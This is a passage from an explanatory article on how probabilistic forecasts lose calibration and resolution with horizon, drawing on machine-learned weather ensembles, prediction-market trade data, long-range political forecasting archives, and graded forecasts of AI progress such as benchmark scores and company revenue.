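Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, tried several other losses, including one that scores the whole map at once. Skill was broadly similar, and every loss that explicitly accounted for scale made the maps more realistic. This suggests the success of CRPS training doesn't depend on scoring each point separately. These losses all score an ensemble as a distribution, so runs don't have to resemble the average to score well.

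ECMWF adopted the split-map loss in the second version of AIFS ENS, which went into operation on 12 May 2026. The same upgrade also made the single-forecast version of AIFS somewhat less smooth. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the gain in realism did not directly improve that version's verification scores. The squared-error formula gives a reason to expect this, since a more active map needs a higher correlation with the weather to keep the same error.

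### Google DeepMind's newer ensemble

Google DeepMind also trained GenCast's successor, FGN, on the CRPS at single locations. This could in principle produce maps whose neighbouring points don't fit together, because a separate model for each location could get a perfect score. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) think the network's design prevents this. All the variation in each step's 87 million output values comes from only 32 random numbers, so the easiest way to get the right range of values everywhere is probably to learn how weather in different places varies together.

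FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. The error of its ensemble mean was 5.8% lower. For averages over whole regions, which depend on how neighbouring points vary together, its CRPS was 8.7% better. Its spread stayed close to its error at all lead times, and its maps did not blur even at day 15. It ran eight times faster than GenCast because it needs only one pass per step.

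With this method, some humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal grid. One of the four networks in the ensemble also produced unstable forecasts during testing, and the team had to replace it.

FGN improves both the distribution and the individual maps, but a single run again has a high squared error. In Pereira and colleagues' results for 2022, one FGN run had an error of 816 at ten days, compared with 815 for climatology and 673 for Aurora, a model whose maps had lost much of their detail. Google offers FGN as WeatherNext 2. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (Google, September 2026) announced a later model that adds live satellite data and hourly updates.

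### Setting the spread with guidance strength

Some diffusion models let forecasters change the spread after training. Martin and colleagues did this with models that directly forecast day 7, week 4 or a month centred on week 12, instead of moving forward a few hours at a time. During training they hid the recent weather in 10% of the examples, so each network learned to generate both climatology and forecasts based on recent conditions.

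A number w, the guidance strength, sets how much the forecast depends on those conditions. If p(x) is the climatological distribution and p(x | now) is the forecast distribution given recent weather, the combined distribution is proportional to

p(x | now)ʷ p(x)¹⁻ʷ

This is climatology at w = 0 and the ordinary forecast at w = 1. Suppose climatology is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct forecast today has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The last column of the table gives the squared error of the forecast mean, averaged over many days across which the correct mean has variance 0.5.

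| Guidance strength w | Mean of today's forecast | Squared spread | Average squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Weaker guidance widens the distribution and moves its mean towards climatology, as a longer horizon does, while stronger guidance narrows the distribution and moves its mean further from climatology. If the ordinary forecast is right, any change in the guidance weight w raises the squared error of the mean.

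Martin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forecast day 7 of a simulated atmosphere from 400 starting dates. At w = 0, the ensemble's spread was close to that of climatology, and it fell steadily as w rose. Near w = 1, the spread matched the error and the CRPS was lowest. At higher w, the spread kept shrinking while the error grew, so the forecasts became overconfident.

The experiment shows that guidance can control the spread, but because w = 1 already worked well, it doesn't show how much guidance would help a badly calibrated forecast of real weather. Changing w requires no retraining, but choosing a good value takes past forecasts and outcomes. Guidance corrects the distribution and doesn't sharpen blurred maps. The four-week forecasts look smooth, but they are forecasts of a weekly average, and real weekly averages are smoother than the weather on any one day.

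## Archives of resolved questions: calibration by horizon

Forecasting websites and prediction markets keep records of what people predicted and what happened. These archives cover elections, wars, sport and prices, and some of the forecasts reach years ahead. They are much less uniform than weather records, because a weather centre forecasts the same quantities at every lead time, while people rarely ask the same questions five years ahead as they do a day ahead.

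### Market prices at different horizons

Le analysed 353 million trades, up to the end of 2025, in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange where people can trade under pseudonyms. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, time left and trade size, and estimated the calibration slope in each. If the intercept is small, a slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a one-cent change changes the log-odds a lot.

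Averaged over the groups, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. At a slope of 1.32, contracts at 70 cents pay out about 75% of the time. The subjects differ a lot:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
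| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying out, assuming a slope of 1.83 and no intercept. Sports prices were close to calibrated up to about a week ahead and too close to 50% beyond that. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days. Le suggests this may be because traders overreact to storm forecasts.

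These differences don't depend on the formula. When Le fitted a flexible curve to all horizons together, political contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time and weather contracts about 69%.

### Why a slope above 1 is excess compression

Suppose a market lists many contracts, half of which will pay out. The table compares its prices a day ahead with two versions of its prices a month ahead.

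| Market | Prices | Share that pays out | Variance across prices | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | 90 and 10 cents | 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 1 |
| A month ahead, calibrated | 70 and 30 cents | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 1 |
| A month ahead, compressed | 70 and 30 cents | 82.5% and 17.5% | 0.04 | 1.83 |

In both versions, the prices a month ahead are closer together than those a day ahead. In the calibrated version this is justified, because the traders can't yet tell the contracts apart any better. In the compressed version the traders can tell them apart better than their prices reflect, so anyone who bought all the 70-cent contracts would receive 82.5 cents for each on average.

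Calibrated forecasts have a slope of 1 at every horizon, even when the forecasts are close together. A slope that rises with the horizon therefore measures compression beyond the justified loss of spread.

Le's political contracts fit the compressed version. Of the six subjects, politics had the worst reliability term (0.024) but the best resolution (0.147) and the lowest Brier score (0.119). Traders were good at telling which political events would happen, but the prices were less extreme than their knowledge justified. A perfect correction, fitted with hindsight, would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.095.

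### How much the slopes can bear

All trades in one contract share one outcome, and contracts on the same election largely depend on the same votes, so 353 million trades amount to far fewer independent tests. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors of the slopes were about 50 times larger than if every trade were independent. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes between the 216 groups is estimation noise. Horizon accounts for about 19% of the variation, with a plausible range of 11% to 29%.

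The period also contains only one US presidential election. If most favourites win in a single election, their contracts will look underpriced even if the prices were reasonable. Contracts on the Electoral College had slopes between 1.53 and 2.87 at different horizons, while those on the Trump administration ranged from 0.54 to 1.64. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) describes a report that found the opposite pattern in US primaries. The report, by a watchdog group called the Campaign for Accountability, covered 645 contests. In the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than Kalshi's prices on the previous day implied. This is one analysis by an advocacy organisation, at one horizon, but it is a reason not to apply Le's political slope to every political contract.

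The slopes in the table weight each trade by its number of contracts. Counting each trade equally lowers the political slopes by 0.33 on average, from about 1.50 to about 1.17.

Another worry is that people trade different contracts a month ahead than in the last hour. Le checked this with 2,859 contracts that people traded in each of four periods, from over a month ahead to the last day. In this set, the slope rose from 1.34 on the last day to 1.63 over a month ahead for politics, and from 0.89 to 1.37 for sports. The slopes for weather and cryptocurrency became erratic, because few such contracts stay open that long.

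Political prices on Polymarket were again too moderate, with an average slope of 1.45, but slopes there rise much less with horizon than on Kalshi. Averaged over politics, sports and cryptocurrency, Kalshi's slope rises from 1.09 at three to six hours to 1.61 beyond a month, while Polymarket's rises from 1.13 to 1.16. Polymarket's slope for politics alone is 1.08 beyond a month. The evidence that political prices are compressed is therefore stronger than the evidence that compression grows with the horizon.

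### One million forecasts

In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, published a study in *PNAS* that seems more favourable to the markets. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, covers about a million resolved contracts in twelve subjects, at horizons from hours to years. The contracts came from the platforms Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold (where people bet play money) and Metaculus (where they enter probabilities without betting). Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

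According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later, mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The reliability term of the Brier score stayed near zero while the resolution term rose, as expected in theory for good forecasts as the date approaches.

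One calibrated forecast can beat another by having more resolution, as the ideal forecaster beats the climatological one. Calibration alone therefore doesn't justify the comment "Can't beat that," which the economist Alex Tabarrok makes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), a post that quotes the study's abstract.

The team also found that the platforms gave too high a probability to events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low a probability to events involving elections. According to Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, an interview with Gilead, security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Forecasts of war were more accurate than forecasts of peace, which Gilead attributes to wishful thinking.

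### Do the two studies conflict?

They mostly measure different things. Gilead told Globes that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, where Le also finds prices fairly close to calibrated. Suppose 100 contracts are priced at 75 cents. Eighty are about sport and economics and pay out 76% of the time, ten are about politics and pay out 89% of the time, and ten are about security and pay out 63% of the time. Together they pay out 76% of the time, so a graph of all 100 would show almost perfect calibration, even though a fifth of the prices are off by 12 points or more.

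The studies also measure time differently. The first quarter of a contract's life ends 18 hours before the outcome if the contract lasts a day, and nine months before if it lasts a year. Prices at that point can be well calibrated across all contracts even if they are compressed for the minority that are months from their outcome.

A bias in one direction also differs from compression. If security events priced at 75% happen 63% of the time and those priced at 25% happen 37% of the time, the prices are too extreme and the slope is below 1. If those priced at 25% instead happen 15% of the time, the prices are too high, which changes the intercept more than the slope. The reported direction of the bias fits the second case better, but the 75% figure alone fits both.

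The two sets of results may conflict on elections. A tendency to underestimate events would mean that contracts at 20 cents pay out more than 20% of the time, while compression towards 50% would mean that they pay out less often. But Le's political category also includes government policy, and Le gives more weight to heavily traded contracts, so the results needn't contradict each other. Estimating slopes and intercepts for both datasets with the same categories, horizons and weights would settle the question.

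### Why market prices might be compressed

A trader who thinks a 70-cent contract has an 83% chance of paying out should want to buy it, and such purchases should raise the price, though several things can prevent this.

**Trading costs.** Kalshi's fee for a contract priced at p dollars is 7 cents times p(1 − p), or about 1.5 cents for a contract at 70 cents. That leaves more than 11 cents of expected profit. The average fee was lower in politics (1.18 cents) than in sports (1.33 cents), so fees can't explain why political prices were more compressed. Le's data don't include other trading costs, such as the gap between buying and selling prices.

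**Money tied up.** A buyer has to pay now and wait for the outcome. If she could earn 5% interest elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in a year with 95% probability is worth only 90.5 cents to her. Somebody betting against the event would need a price above 95.2 cents. Any price between the two can therefore last, even if everybody knows the true probability. For an event with a 5% chance, the range is 4.8 to 9.5 cents. Most of each range lies on the side of the true probability nearer 50%, so tying up money does compress prices, and more so at longer horizons. But over one week the interest on 83 cents is less than a tenth of a cent, which is too little to explain Le's political slope of 1.83 at two to seven days. The effect could matter for contracts that last a year or more, unless the exchange pays interest on the stakes.

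**Risk preferences.** Some people enjoy long shots, or overestimate small probabilities, and will pay 10 cents for a 5% chance. Since the two sides of a contract add up to about a dollar, the favourite then costs about 90 cents instead of 95, and the slope is 1.34. Bettors at racetracks have shown this favourite–longshot bias for decades. But a general taste for long shots should make prices too moderate in every subject, and in the last day of trading Kalshi's prices for weather and entertainment were mostly too extreme. Cautious traders can also fail to correct a wrong price, because each will stake only a small part of her money on it.

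When traders disagree, a price need not equal their average belief, even without fees or delays, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. Suppose each trader stakes the same amount, and their probabilities are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Those who think the contract is underpriced buy "yes" and the others buy "no". The market balances at 71 cents, because 71% of the traders then have a probability above 71%. Their average belief is 80%, and if they all held that belief, the price would be 80 cents. Le thinks strong and opposing convictions may explain why political prices are so compressed. People probably disagree more at long horizons, so disagreement could also explain a rise in the slope.

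One of Le's findings fits none of these neatly. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, and single-contract trades had a slope of 1.19. If large traders had better information, one would expect the opposite. Large political trades also tended to occur closer to the outcome, so horizon doesn't explain the gap. Part of it may come from large orders that Kalshi records as several trades, since grouping those trades reduced the gap from 0.53 to about 0.42. On Polymarket the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

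Combining people with different evidence can also make prices under-confident. Platforms without money help to separate this effect from the financial explanations. On 798 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, the community forecast less than a year ahead, a median that gives more weight to recent entries, had a Brier score of 0.151. Calibrated forecasts with equally moderate probabilities would have scored 0.172. The forecasts were therefore too close to 50%, although nobody paid a fee or tied up any money.

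### Long-range questions are different questions

Older archives seem to show that accuracy doesn't fall with the horizon at all. PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists have recorded predictions since 2008, collected 47,548 forecasts in its first 13 years:

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Score expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
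| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The forecasts for more than five years ahead have the best score. The average of p(1 − p), in the last column, falls too, so people stated more extreme probabilities at long range. The theory predicts that probabilities for the same kind of event become less extreme as the horizon grows.

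The likely reason is that people ask different questions about the distant future, many of them about dramatic changes that probably won't happen. A forecaster who always gives the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.24 if 40% of short-range events happen, and a better score of 0.09 if only 10% of long-range events do. On Metaculus, where moderators check the questions, the community forecast's score did get slightly worse beyond a year, from 0.151 to about 0.17.

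Differences between questions can hide a loss of accuracy at long horizons, even one that affects every question. Suppose a website has 80 difficult questions that open a month before the outcome, and forecasts on them score 0.20, where lower is better. It also has 20 easy questions that open five years ahead, and forecasts on these score 0.10 at first and 0.05 in the last month. The average score is then 0.10 at five years and 0.17 at one month, although the forecasts on every long question improved as the date approached. There is also evidence from PredictionBook that forecasts on the same question became more accurate over time.

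PredictionBook's users also overestimated how often things would happen, especially at long range. A straight line fitted to half of the data lowers an 80% forecast to 74% for horizons under a year and to 58% for horizons over five years. It also lowers a long-range forecast of 20% to 6%. Since the line lowers both high and low forecasts, the main fault was overestimation rather than compression towards 50%. The fit was rough, and the corrected forecasts in the other half of the data were still not well calibrated at horizons over a year.

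Part of this apparent optimism may come from how the archive measures the horizon. PredictionBook's figures use the time until a question resolved, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen within five years. Each gets a forecast of 20% on the first day, and 20 of the events happen, four in each year. The 16 questions that resolve in the first four years all resolve "yes". The other 84 resolve in the fifth year, and only four of them, about 5%, resolve "yes". The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but they look much too low at short horizons and much too high at the longest one. Measuring the horizon to the deadline instead avoids this problem.

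Leaving out unresolved questions causes a different error. Two years after those 100 questions open, an archive of resolved questions contains only eight of them, and for all eight the event happened. A young archive can therefore make long-range forecasters look too cautious, so it is best to include a group of questions only after its deadline has passed.

Comparing early and late forecasts on the same questions, as Le did with the 2,859 contracts, removes differences in question difficulty. The questions can still be atypical, because people choose which ones to open years ahead, and their outcomes can share a cause. The same pandemic made many forecasts from 2015 for 2020 wrong or right, so hundreds of five-year forecasts from one year may contain only a few independent tests.

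Accuracy at long horizons depends on the forecaster as well as the question. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Given what they know, regular forecasters may be right to stay close to the base rate at 300 days, but a better forecaster should not follow them.

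### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Very few archives include forecasts made more than ten years ahead. Philip Tetlock's project on expert political judgment, which began in the 1980s, mostly used horizons of one to five years. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, and the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolations of base rates when they forecast changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. The project also asked some questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, and the last of them could be scored only in 2022.

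Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The questions asked how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one verifiable test explosion, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose subjects in which change occurred in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. Each exercise had at least 25 forecasters, each making at least 25 forecasts. Experts were people with postgraduate training in a relevant field who saw the subject as central to their work.

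Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy fell faster as the horizon lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. So how quickly forecasts lose information seems to depend on the subject, and knowledge that improves five-year forecasts may still help somewhat with 25-year forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude, their probability scale was flawed and their forecasters had little time to think. There were also few outcomes. India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998 and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, so one more country could change the scores noticeably. The researchers checked this by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage would have been larger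 if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Questions of this kind also need care when we compare spread across horizons, because "within 25 years" is a different event from "within five years". If a country has a constant risk f each year, its risk over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A country with a yearly risk of 2% has a 10% risk over five years and a 40% risk over 25. For a country with a yearly risk of 0.1%, the figures are 0.5% and 2.5%. The gap between the right forecasts for the two countries therefore grows from about 9 points over five years to 37 over 25. If a forecaster gives the riskier country 10% for five years and only 12% for 25, her long-range forecasts are too close together, unless she has a reason to think the danger will soon pass.

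People often form an impression of how dangerous a country is, turn it into a probability for the shortest period and then barely adjust it for longer ones. This mistake can improve their scores. If a forecaster starts much too high, at 50% for five years, the formula gives 97% for 25 years, but if she says 60% instead, her two errors partly cancel out. A good score at 25 years is therefore weak evidence that she reasoned well about the horizon, and her forecasts for all three periods together are better evidence than any one of them.

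## Forecasts of AI progress scored against outcomes

AI progress forecasts have a much shorter record than weather or election forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Most of the scored outcomes come from 2025 and 2026 and were forecast a few weeks to three years ahead. Many of them depend on the same few technical advances.

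### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 did. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
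|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two medians were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were 13 and 20 points too low. Of the few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many had forecast lower scores because they thought AI companies would avoid reporting high ones, which would draw attention to the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

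Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure accounts for only about 40% of the miss, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Forecasters erred in the other direction on public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

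Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three related questions are weak evidence about skill.

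*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated within about two years, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. In July 2026 they raised this preliminary estimate to 75%.

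The figure is 58–66% when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over individual predictions, with a median of 84%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

Such grades can depend on which version of a forecast is scored, as a prediction about coding shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a person, and reports the length of task that an AI model completes 80% of the time. (METR calls this length the model's "time horizon", which is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks.) Task length grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error.

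A scenario describes a single path and attaches no probabilities to it, so progress at 65% of the predicted pace shows that the path was too fast, but not that the forecasters were overconfident.

One-year forecasts of benchmarks had been much less accurate earlier in the decade. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Beliefs Across Time*, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. Their median forecast for June 2022 was about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best score by then was about 50%, a level they had forecast for 2025. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, but overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering.

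### A panel that AI progress kept overtaking

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three rounds, with 339 experts. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Few of the questions have formally resolved, but AI systems have already reached or passed several of the forecast levels:

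| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, before the survey closed |
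| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

The programming result, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, was less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. The new model solved five, but earlier models together had already solved three different ones.

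The task-length forecasts came from the April–May 2026 round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. When the survey opened, the longest task length was 1.5 hours, so the experts were predicting that it would more than double in eight months. It doubled in under three weeks, when METR added one new model, so the result may reflect the timing of a release as much as the speed of progress.

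In the same round, people again rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's ratings barely changed.

LEAP also asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles of each forecast, which show how uncertain people say they are. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' distributions on each question and split the total variance into the width of individual distributions and disagreement between experts. Across all such questions, width accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. For the public, width accounted for only 37%.

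A typical expert's distribution had a standard deviation of about 70% of the panel's (the square root of 0.49), so one expert's range will usually understate the panel's uncertainty. On whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of experts put the probability at 30% or less and a quarter put it at 81% or more.

The combined distributions also widened with the horizon, as the theory predicts for a trending quantity. For the share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, the middle half of the distribution ran from 1.1% to 6.8% for 2027 and from 8.4% to 53.8% for 2040.

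*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

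Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, also grades his own forecasts. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside his stated interval. The other two forecasts were much too slow. If his intervals were the 25th-to-75th percentile ranges that LEAP asks for, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. He agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't.

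Some forecasts have overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The failures include AI writing 90% of code by 2025 and AI surpassing any human by the end of that year. The site picks loud predictions, which favours extreme ones. More careful forecasters have also considered faster progress plausible than what occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that by August 2025 AI would complete eight-hour tasks half of the time. Progress that year was faster than before, with task length doubling every 135 days instead of 185, but too slow to reach that level.

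### Three years ahead and longer

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made their last changes on 31 October, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred:

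| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

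Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that continued the current trend, and the groups' medians, though more accurate than individuals, didn't clearly beat it either. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People who did well on the resolved questions did not share a consistent view of the risks to humanity by 2100, so readers can't use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, too, people who expected human-level AI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late.

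A few outcomes that were forecast to be decades away have already happened, so we can compare them with the forecasts. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as important as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, 28 years earlier. The median alone doesn't show how wrong the researchers were, since someone with a median of 2054 might still have given 2026 a small but reasonable probability. Todd himself put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Short-range forecasts were hardly better. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

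Most other long-range forecasts can be studied only through their revisions. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap between their answers in the second survey suggests that many respondents did not have a settled distribution for either.

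### Four explanations for the misses

A forecaster may have given too much weight to an outdated base rate. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between. If the two trends were equally likely, halfway was the best single number, but his range should have included both. Moving towards the older trend was an error only to the extent that the evidence already favoured the faster one.

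The base rate can also come from the wrong class of cases. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report put human-level AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes much of the forecast's lateness to the assumption that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates put the gain at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, and later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

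Another explanation is that forecasters' distributions were too narrow. In the 2022 tournament, AI outcomes were above the forecasts and climate outcomes were below them, as one would expect if forecasters were overconfident about technology in general. Some forecasts in the AI Digest survey were also too high and others too low. Wider ranges would have helped in all these cases, whereas raising every forecast would have made the climate ones worse.

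Forecasters may instead be biased in one direction, expecting too little from AI year after year. The mathematics and coding results fit this, and so does LEAP, where experts' forecasts for some benchmarks were still too low in late 2025, after researchers had documented the earlier underestimates. But a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, mentioned in Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

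The misses could also come from a single surprise. The same few advances, such as larger models and training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, raised scores on mathematics, coding and reading together. Forecasters who underestimated those advances would be wrong on all the related questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see no special problem with AI forecasting for this reason. They think people made a single mistake in underestimating progress between 2022 and 2026, and that later errors should be smaller. Others think that adjusting a historical base rate, which works well for politics, does badly in AI compared with reasoning from big ideas such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power.

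### How surprising were the tournament results?

Take the probabilities that superforecasters gave to the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and treat each as the chance of a score at least that high. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of all three would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

All three scores depend on how good the best language models are, so the three results are not independent. If they were, a forecaster with correct probabilities would see all three about once in 740 tournaments, which would be strong evidence of a serious error. Because they are related, the chance of all three could be higher. It is at most 7.2%, the chance of the least likely result, and it reaches that limit if any progress large enough to produce the MMLU result would also have produced the other two.

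The table shows values in between, assuming that a bell curve describes each score and that every pair of scores has the same correlation.

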